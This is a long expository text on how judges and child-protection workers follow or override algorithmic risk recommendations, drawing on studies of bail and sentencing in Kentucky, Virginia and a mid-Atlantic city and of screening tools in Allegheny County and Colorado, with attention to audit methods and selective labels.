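About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. An auditor who assumed that judges would follow the recommendations would have expected lenient bail almost to triple. The legislature could have set a stricter cut-off with the same checklist. Albright calculates that recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4 would have matched existing practice. Both cut-offs are compatible with the same predictions, so an audit of the predictions' accuracy could not have shown which cut-off was right.

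After the change, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose about 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%, so judges were still overriding the recommendation in more than half of these cases. The rate for high-risk defendants barely moved. The rise in agreement was nearly three times the 5.6-point rise in Dane County, where decisions matched the software's recommendations far more often. A court that tracked only overrides might have missed this rise and concluded that its judges were ignoring the law.

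### Subtracting one gap from another

As in Dane County, other changes could distort a before-and-after comparison. The law was about 150 pages long, and one part required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people who came before a judge. Albright excluded those offences, leaving about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. She then used high-risk defendants as a comparison group, since they faced the same courts in the same months but received no recommendation. If judges had become more lenient for some general reason, high-risk defendants should have benefited too.

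A change in the courts might have affected high-risk defendants differently from the rest, though, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 have nearly the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 points got a recommendation for lenient bail. The two groups also differ in other ways. The officer called defendants with 13 points "moderate risk" and those with 14 "high risk", and the share with a previous felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60% at that point on the scale. Both differences existed before the law, so their effect can be measured in the earlier data and subtracted.

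| | Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off | Possible causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | Risk label, felony record |
| After the law | 12.7 points | Risk label, felony record, recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | Recommendation |

Defendants with 14 points received lenient bail 16% of the time, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. Economists call this method a difference-in-discontinuities design.

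The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges heard the levels for the first time in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points comes from the label rather than the recommendation. To estimate how much, Albright used the scale's other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

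About a fifth of the label's effect at the upper cut-off may therefore be mixed in with the recommendation's effect. The label's effect is at most 8.1 points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, which leaves at least 4.6 points for the recommendation. From this comes Albright's latest estimate that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for marginal cases.

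Earlier drafts gave other figures. McKay, working from a September 2024 draft, reports a 50% increase for defendants just below the cut-off. In the 2025 version, 50% is the increase for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, before any adjustment for the label. The 30 to 40% range reflects uncertainty about the label but not sampling error, so it is not a full margin of error. The data from before the law cover less than three months.

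Albright also examined people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk points. A judge learns nothing new from seeing such a defendant labelled "low risk", yet the share given lenient bail rose for this group as well, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. This is probably the study's best evidence that the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the prediction.

### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. Because of selective labels, the public can see mistaken releases but not needless detentions. After June 2011, a judge who had followed the recommendation could blame the legislature. Albright cites a report that judges in New York told their courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal over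 low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a model. A needless detention costs the judge *c*₁, and releasing someone who offends costs her *c*₂. If she puts the risk of an offence at *p*, the expected cost of release is *p* × *c*₂ and the expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. She should release the defendant if

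*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

With a cost of 1 for a mistaken detention and 3 for a mistaken release, for example, the judge releases anyone whose risk she puts at 25% or less. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost for mistakes that go against the recommendation. The costs in the table are invented. Its last row shows Albright's version, in which a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong.

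| Situation | Cost of a needless detention | Cost of a release that goes wrong | Judge releases if the risk is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Software recommends detention, and overriding it wrongly costs 2 extra | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Software recommends release, and overriding it wrongly costs 1 extra | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Software recommends release, and the judge takes only half the blame | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |

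Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% risk of offending. She would detain him if she had no recommendation, but would release him if the recommendation were to release, even though she still thought his risk was 30%.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed cost for any override, whether or not the decision is a mistake. A fixed cost of 0.6 would also move the judge's threshold to 40%, because she would then release whenever 3*p* ≤ (1 − *p*) + 0.6. Bail records can't show which version is right, because they all lead to the same decisions. In Kentucky, an extra penalty for needless detention seems the least likely, because such mistakes stay hidden. But the law began offering judges protection from blame and requiring them to explain overrides on the same day, so some of the effect may come from the small effort of giving a reason.

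If a recommendation only provides information, a judge who interprets it correctly will on average decide at least as well with it as without it. But if overriding the recommendation has drawbacks for her, she may follow it even when something she learned at the hearing supports a different decision, and her decisions can be worse than they would be without the software. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding recommendations in borderline cases, or less often giving the recommendation that judges follow too readily.

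Their model also creates a problem for output audits, because the best recommendation can differ from the best decision. In one example, the judge and the software each have one equally useful piece of information, and wrongly releasing a defendant is three times as bad as wrongly detaining one. Software that decided alone should release only defendants whose risk it puts at 25% or less. Software that advises a judge should recommend release for risks up to 50%, since the judge will use her own information to pick out the dangerous cases. An auditor who graded the recommendations as if they were final decisions would find the better design far too lenient.

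### Telling a change of cost from a change of belief

If recommendations work only by changing what judges believe, they should have no effect on judges who already know the prediction. Albright tested this in Kentucky, and the result counts against the belief explanation but doesn't rule it out. "Moderate risk" is a rank, not a probability, so a judge might infer from the recommendation that few moderate-risk defendants cause trouble, since otherwise the legislature would not recommend releasing them. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute and they thought they should, with little concern about blame.

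Asking judges to estimate each defendant's risk with and without the recommendation would give more direct evidence of whether it changes their beliefs. If their decisions changed but their estimates didn't, the recommendation affected their decisions in some other way.

Mistaken recommendations are of limited use for this purpose. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, in which officials' arithmetic errors sometimes made the recommendations too high or too low. These errors changed the sentences. This is good evidence that recommendations influence judges, but a judge who did not notice the error may have believed the number.

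Another approach is to study judges when they are more exposed to blame but the recommendations stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. Judges learn nothing about a defendant from the date of an election, so a change in their beliefs about defendants is an unlikely explanation.

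But judges may just become harsher before elections, with or without software. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) cite research showing that judges give longer sentences as re-election approaches. General harshness would also raise agreement with recommendations to detain, so the result fits the blame explanation without proving it. The evidence for that explanation would be stronger if the same judges had also more often followed recommendations to release, which harshness alone would not produce.

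Evidence from immigration detention has a different weakness. According to Albright, a study by Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The agency changed the software's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

### Kentucky's jails hardly emptied

The Kentucky law was meant to reduce the number of people in jail, and by that measure it achieved little. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years the rate had fallen below its pre-reform level.

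Albright's 15 points and these 4 points are consistent because they measure different things. When a judge grants lenient bail to someone who would have paid anyway, the defendant keeps his money but the jail population stays the same. Many defendants who have to post money do so. Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail but 63% were released, which implies that nearly half of those asked for money posted it, though this figure is rough because the two studies use somewhat different samples.

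The rise in lenient bail also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail initially rose by 13 points, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that "Judges were going back to their prior ways". Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimate covers roughly the first two years. The next month, Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool later used in Dane County, and that change could explain some of the later decline.

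Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. The median Kentucky judge in Stevenson and Doleac's data granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70% and others almost never. According to a draft by Albright (2023), the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, and the differences between judges contributed to this. The gap could widen even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, as long as the judges who followed the recommendations most had a larger share of white defendants.

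### A real effect in Virginia that cancelled out

In 2002 Virginia adopted a sentencing tool that used risk scores to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk and recommend them for diversion. Diversion meant probation or a community sanction, or a shorter stay in jail for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison. The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

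After judges were given recommendations, the diversion rate among eligible offenders fell from 34% to 33%, and the incarceration rate rose from 81% to 82%. The rates add up to more than 100% because a person diverted from prison to jail counts in both. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the diversion rate could have risen by up to 25% if judges had followed the recommendations. The median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, while the strictest judges diverted around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%.

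*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that recommending diversion had a clear effect on sentencing, although the figures above make it look as though the tool did nothing. Offenders who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The paper also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool was introduced, and found no net change in incarceration or sentence length, with a precise estimate.

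Both results can be true because the comparison at the cut-off doesn't include anyone sentenced without the tool. Suppose judges without the tool would incarcerate 80 of every 100 offenders near the cut-off. With it, they incarcerate 77 of every 100 who receive the diversion recommendation and 83 of every 100 who don't. The gap is 6 points, but if the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is still 80%. Judges may have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be stricter. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones.

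An effect at a cut-off shows that judges respond to a recommendation, but not how many decisions the tool changed overall or in which direction. To learn that, researchers also need to know how decisions changed on each side of the cut-off. In Kentucky, judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before, so the recommendation increased lenient bail overall. In Virginia, the changes on the two sides offset each other.

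Although the scores affected individual sentences, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Under the rules of Virginia's tool for sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence and a low score changed nothing, so one would expect the tool to lengthen sentences. Offenders just above the relevant cut-off did receive sentences 34% longer than those just below it. But after Virginia introduced the tool, sex offenders as a whole were less likely to go to prison or jail and received shorter sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically, since they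 could cite it if the offender committed another crime. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They did not test it directly, but Albright proposes the same mechanism for Kentucky.

### Where judges had other aims

Virginia's judges were systematically more lenient toward young offenders than the non-violent tool recommended. Age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so the tool gave young offenders high scores. In simulations by Stevenson and Doleac, full compliance would have made young offenders 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. An audit of the scores would have correctly predicted that the tool would disadvantage the young, but the predicted effect would have been nearly four times the actual one. Courts have long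 treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable, and judges continued to do so after the tool rated young offenders as higher risk.

The evidence on race is weaker. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, though they can't exclude a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts where the tool appeared to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. That pattern looks like selective adherence, but the judges may have been responding to other differences between the cases.

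Other researchers have studied why judges disregard such tools. Albright cites ethnographic work by Christin and by Pruss that found people use algorithms differently from how institutions expect them to. Garrett and Monahan note in *Judging Risk* that a federal judge found bail judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations to release as much as 66% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac emphasise how judges get and keep their jobs. Kentucky's judges face elections and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature, so judges in both states have reason to fear looking soft on crime. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. But the reform changed much else about bail, so the drop can't be attributed to how the state selects judges.

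*Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about Virginia's non-violent tool, found that the tool's use depended partly on whether the local community had alternative programmes. Without them, a judge who agrees that an offender is low risk may still have nowhere to send him except jail. This probably does not explain all the overrides, since Stevenson and Doleac found low diversion rates even in many of the state's most populous counties.

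## Whether bail judges in a large US city improved on the algorithm when they overrode it

Judges in Kentucky overrode more than half of the recommendations for lenient bail, but that doesn't show whether they were right to. A judge may override a recommendation because she has information the software lacks, or because she misjudges the defendant. *Man and machine* lists the limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions as a research gap. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to address this gap in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

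The city's software gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, which is about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. The judge gets a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts the software doesn't use, such as whether the defendant is homeless or has a telephone. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

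Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They still seem to have paid attention to the recommendations. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changes from release to detain, although defendants just above and below it have similar records. The score on the report also changes from 5 to 6 at the cutoff, so the drop could be due to the recommendation, the score or both, effects that Albright tried to separate in Kentucky. The drop also doesn't show whether judges overrode the recommendation in the right cases.

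### Three judges who override equally often

Suppose the software recommends releasing 80 of every 100 defendants and detaining 20. If all 100 were released, 12 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 would miss court or be arrested again, which Angelova and colleagues call misconduct. Judges A and B each override 20 recommendations by detaining 10 of the 80 and releasing 10 of the 20.

| | Detained against the recommendation | Released against the recommendation | Misconduct among the 80 people released |
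|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | none | none | 12 (15%) |
| Judge A | 10, of whom 5 would have committed misconduct | 10, of whom 1 does | 8 (10%) |
| Judge B | 10, of whom 1 would have committed misconduct | 10, of whom 5 do | 16 (20%) |

Both judges override the software 20% of the time, but A improves on it and B does worse. B would even do better by releasing 80 of the 100 defendants at random. Since 18 of the 100 would commit misconduct, that would give an average misconduct rate of 18%.

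Judge C agrees with the software about who is riskiest but is stricter, and releases only the 60 people with the lowest scores. She also overrides 20 recommendations. Her misconduct rate will probably be below 15%, but only because she detains more people. To avoid mistaking strictness for skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with a version of the software whose cut-off they move until it releases the same share of defendants as she does:

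effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − software's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The result is −5 points for A, +5 for B and zero for C. Because the release rates are equal, whoever has less misconduct among the people released has also detained fewer people needlessly. The result therefore doesn't depend on how bad a needless detention is compared with a release that goes wrong, which mattered a lot in Dane County.

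### Using other judges' cases to fill the gap

Selective labels make the software's misconduct rate hard to calculate. Judge B released 70 of the 80 people the software recommended releasing, and 11 of them committed misconduct. She detained the other 10, so what they would have done if released is unknown. The software's rate could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 26%, and B's 20% could be better or worse.

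Her colleagues' cases can narrow this range. The city rotates judges through shifts, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. Angelova and colleagues checked that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges after accounting for the shift. If another judge released all 80 people the software would release, and 12 of them committed misconduct, then 15% is a good estimate of the misconduct rate if Judge B had also released everyone the software would release.

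The researchers take all defendants up to a given score and plot the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those she released. They then draw a straight line through the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate where the release rate is 100%, so the method doesn't require a judge who releases everyone. Repeating this for different scores gives the software's misconduct rate at different release rates.

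### Nine in ten did worse than the software

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 points higher than the software's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the software and 10% did better. The published version, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), reports the same shares. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which judges are in the 10%, but the differences don't seem to be just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

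This seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that replacing the judge with the software would make decisions worse. But the Wisconsin software was much harsher than the judge, while the city's software recommended release in about 84% of cases and its judges released 83%. The Wisconsin judge also heard from lawyers before deciding, whereas the city's judges mostly decided from a written report and so had less information to add.

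Angelova and colleagues' estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery is much less certain. They put the misconduct rate at 14.7% if every defendant were released, and at 15.9% among those actually released. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released. That would be surprising, because the software had recommended detention for 42% of the people who stayed in jail and only 10% of those released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and raising it by one point would raise the 9% by about six. The people in jail could easily have been as risky as those released, or riskier.

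Extending a straight line beyond the data is a weakness. Without it, and with no other assumption about how detained people would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anything from 0% to 98%. To address this, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the software. The range is much narrower because at least one judge generally released everyone at the lower scores. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised the share to 98%, and leaving out the adjustment for shifts gave 97%. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery was 92% with the curve and 41% without the adjustment.

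### Judges who may have wanted something else

The method counts it as a mistake when a judge releases a riskier person and detains a safer one. But the judge may have had an aim other than reducing misconduct. Judges in Virginia, for example, spared young offenders because they considered young people less culpable. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They accept that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may have several aims.

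Judges may not limit themselves to the aims the law permits, so the researchers tested several others. Judges might worry about violent crime and care little about missed court dates. But 94% of judges did worse than the software when the researchers counted only violent crime, and 76% did worse when they counted only missed court dates. Judges might also accept more misconduct in exchange for racial fairness, but those who did better on misconduct also tended to have smaller racial gaps.

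A judge might also favour one group, such as young people. She should then do about as well as the software in a comparison among young people only, because she has no reason to favour one young person over another. The researchers made such comparisons by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the software. This doesn't rule out a preference for other groups, such as parents or people with jobs. Judges with such preferences would still do worse at the task the law gives them, but their results wouldn't show that they were bad at predicting misconduct.

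Judges may also have feared blame for overriding, which McLaughlin and Spiess include in their model. But reluctance to override would bring a judge's results closer to the software's, so it does not explain well why most judges did worse. It could instead hide a judge's skill if she follows a recommendation she has reason to doubt.

Money bail is a more serious problem because the study counts a defendant as released if he leaves jail at any point before trial, including by paying bail. Of the people released against a recommendation to detain, 82% had been given money bail. Some judges may have meant to follow the recommendation by setting bail they expected the defendant to be unable to pay. If the defendant paid anyway, the study recorded an override. The 54% override rate for recommendations to detain therefore depends partly on defendants' finances.

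An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), repeats the analysis but counts only people released without money bail. Nearly all judges still did worse than the software, but the share who did worse than a lottery fell from 69% to 8%. Many judges may have misjudged who could pay bail rather than who was dangerous. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they can't know what judges intended when they set bail.

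All the judges saw the recommendations, so the study can't show how they would have decided without them. Judges who did worse than the software would have done alone may still have made better decisions with it than without it. The 90% figure is evidence about how good the judges' overrides were, but not about how the software influenced their decisions.

### What the better judges did differently

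Angelova and colleagues called a judge "low-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the software was at least 90%, and "high-skill" otherwise. This definition of high skill is generous, since it includes a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse than the software. Even so, the high-skill judges as a group had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the software's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

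A court could not have identified the high-skill judges by monitoring override rates, because both groups overrode recommendations about equally often and at similar risk scores. The groups also did not differ significantly in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was one of eight characteristics the researchers examined, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they considered all eight together.

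High-skill and low-skill judges also used the software's inputs in much the same way. For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from those inputs alone. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from how judges used information that the software lacked.

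Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. Having an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misconduct. Low-skill judges also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

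Low-skill judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Their release rates fell by 5.6 points over the following four shifts, while those of high-skill judges hardly changed, though the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The case was almost no evidence about the next defendants, who had no connection to it. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released stayed about the same, so the extra detentions don't seem to have been well chosen.

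### A careful audit of recommendations no judge saw

The same method can correct an output audit for selective labels. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used 595,186 New York City cases decided by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on charges and criminal records, without race, and set it to recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released. They tested whether it recommended release equally often for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

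Nobody knows how each detained person would have behaved if released, but the calculation requires only averages for each race. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They also estimate the share who would commit misconduct and for whom the model recommends release, at 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants. They estimate each share by extending a trend across judges with different release rates to a rate of 100%. Dividing the second share by the first shows how often the model recommends release for people who would commit misconduct. A similar calculation, using the model's overall recommendation rates, gives approximate figures for people who would not.

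| Share recommended for release | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
| People who would not | 85% | 83% | 3 points |

The gap is 7.9 points when weighted by the size of the two groups. About three quarters of the model's raw racial gap of 10.4 points therefore remains between people who would behave alike. An audit of only released defendants would have put the corrected gap 1.2 points lower, so selective labels made little difference in this case.

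This is about as careful as an output audit can be, but it doesn't show how judges would use the recommendations. No judge saw them, because the researchers built the model for the study. The researchers used judges' decisions only to learn how defendants behave. If New York had adopted the model, its judges could have preserved, narrowed or widened the 7.9-point gap.

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared the racial gaps in judges' decisions with the software's. The software also favoured white defendants over others who would behave the same way. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of judges had a larger gap than the software would have had at the same release rate, and about a third had a smaller one. An auditor who used the software's gap to estimate the judges' gaps would therefore have underestimated most of them and overestimated the rest.

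## Child-protection workers who saw risk scores, including wrong ones

Checking whether people override the right recommendations is usually hard, because nobody knows which ones are wrong. Researchers studying the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had to estimate this from other judges' decisions. A more direct check was possible in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced child-protection software in 2016. A fault made the software show call workers some scores that differed from the ones it was designed to calculate, and researchers later worked out the intended scores.

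### From a phone call to a visit

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports of child abuse and neglect from professionals such as teachers and from the public. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that state law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. For the others, which mostly allege neglect, a call worker recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. If they decide to investigate, a different worker visits the family. The county may then offer services or, in severe cases, ask a court to remove the child from the home.

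Since August 2016, call workers have also consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It draws on hundreds of items in public records, such as earlier reports about the family, criminal cases and use of welfare services, and produces a score from 1 to 20. The original version estimated the chance that someone would report a child again and the chance that the authorities would place the child outside the home. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the report. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department, later versions predict only placement, because a high score for new reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

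Officials decide whether to remove a child, so the score predicts their decisions and is only a proxy for harm to the child. An auditor could find that it predicts removals accurately without learning how many of the children were in danger.

If a child scored 18 or more for placement, the tool also labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The call worker could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved. As with Kentucky's bail law, the recommendation was a default that took some extra effort to override.

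### Scores with part of the history missing

The fault was that some of the database queries supplying the model's inputs returned zero instead of a count of earlier events, so a family with a long record could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the stored records and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were the same or close. A few of the differences were unrelated to the fault, because records change as a case develops, for example when the county identifies a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.

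An output audit could easily have missed the problem, because running the model on the county's stored records would have produced the correct scores rather than the ones the workers had seen.

Call workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They also seemed to notice when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. After visiting these families, investigators accepted more than half of those with understated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

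These figures show that workers did not follow the scores blindly, since they would then have treated all reports with the same displayed score alike. But the figures don't show that workers noticed the errors, because a worker who never looked at the score would also investigate families with long histories more often. A comparison over time provides evidence that workers did use the tool. Among reports whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, with a sharp increase in the month of its introduction. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

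In 2022 De-Arteaga and colleagues published a fuller analysis, with a somewhat different sample, that weakens the evidence on low scores. They found that characteristics of the case partly predicted the size of the error, so the fault had not affected cases at random. Among reports with the same correct score, workers investigated those with too low a displayed score more often than those with the right one. A low score can hardly have caused that. These families probably had more serious problems that the model did not capture, and investigators did accept them for services more often. Some of the difference between 60% and 30% therefore probably reflects which families the fault affected.

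The evidence on mistaken labels is even thinner, because the later analysis includes only 41 reports with one. If the earlier figure of 57% rests on a similar number, its margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, and the nine-point difference could be due to chance. In the later analysis, workers investigated reports with a mistaken label more often than similar reports without one, and these investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers describe the pattern as a slight tendency towards automation bias. Such a tendency would not be surprising, since workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore the label but not to follow it.

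There is good evidence that call workers avoided errors of omission, since they investigated about as often when a label was wrongly missing as when it was correctly there. There is weak evidence that they made some errors of commission. It is a little puzzling that the missing label made no difference, because investigations of reports that qualified for it had risen when the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most reports with a wrongly missing label still displayed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general.

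The workers were also in a good position to correct this fault. They could open the records that the queries had failed to retrieve, and many had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. If the model had instead given correct facts the wrong weight, workers could not have found the error by comparing its inputs with the records. It is also unclear whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which also uses the Allegheny fault, found that senior call workers investigated more often than junior and temporary ones when the reports had the same characteristics and displayed scores. A county's follow rate may therefore change when its staff changes, even if the software stays the same.

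### Fewer injuries without more agreement

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar score in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They heard the allegation, looked up the score and talked until they agreed. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove the child within two years. It summarised past records that the workers could mostly look up themselves, and did not use the current allegation.

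The researchers used randomised provision, as in Dane County, but assigned households instead of single cases. A family in the group without scores stayed in that group if someone reported it again during the trial. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but they mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

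Someone who compared only the scores with the decisions would have concluded that the tool had no effect. With or without it, teams investigated about 30% of reports. Without the tool, teams were hardly more likely to investigate children with high scores than children with low ones, and seeing the scores barely changed this. If we treat the top 30% of scores as recommendations to investigate, agreement would be about 58% in both groups, roughly what we would expect if the decisions were unrelated to the scores.

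Yet the children seem to have fared better when teams had the score. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per hundred children, though the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). They had chosen the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six fell, though no individual fall was significant at the 5% level. There was no detectable change in foster placements or in how often people reported the children again, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about placements. Overall, this is decent evidence that the score helped, but it doesn't show reliably how much.

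If the score helped without changing the number of investigations, teams must have chosen different children to investigate. Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Assignment to the groups was random, and the agency didn't visit these children. If they came to less harm in one group, the teams in that group had probably been better at identifying families they could leave alone. The index of harm for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Among the children teams investigated, workers recorded injuries in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it.

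Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings or custody in their notes, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the allegation to the family's past. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed.

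The evidence doesn't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding workers to think about the past. If so, the score's accuracy would matter less than an auditor would assume.

### Why the child at highest risk may not need the visit most

The score estimates a child's risk, but a visit is useful only if it reduces that risk. The benefit of a visit is the difference between what would happen to the child with and without it. Workers who leave a high-scoring child alone may therefore not be ignoring good advice. The table uses invented figures to show how risk and benefit can differ.

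| | Risk of serious injury without a visit | Risk with a visit | Injuries prevented per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families the agency already knows well | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Families with a new problem | 15% | 5% | 10 |

An agency that could visit only one group would prevent five times as many injuries by choosing the families at lower risk. This could happen in practice. In the Colorado county, another visit to a high-scoring child might have added little, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, and many high-scoring children had open cases. By law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

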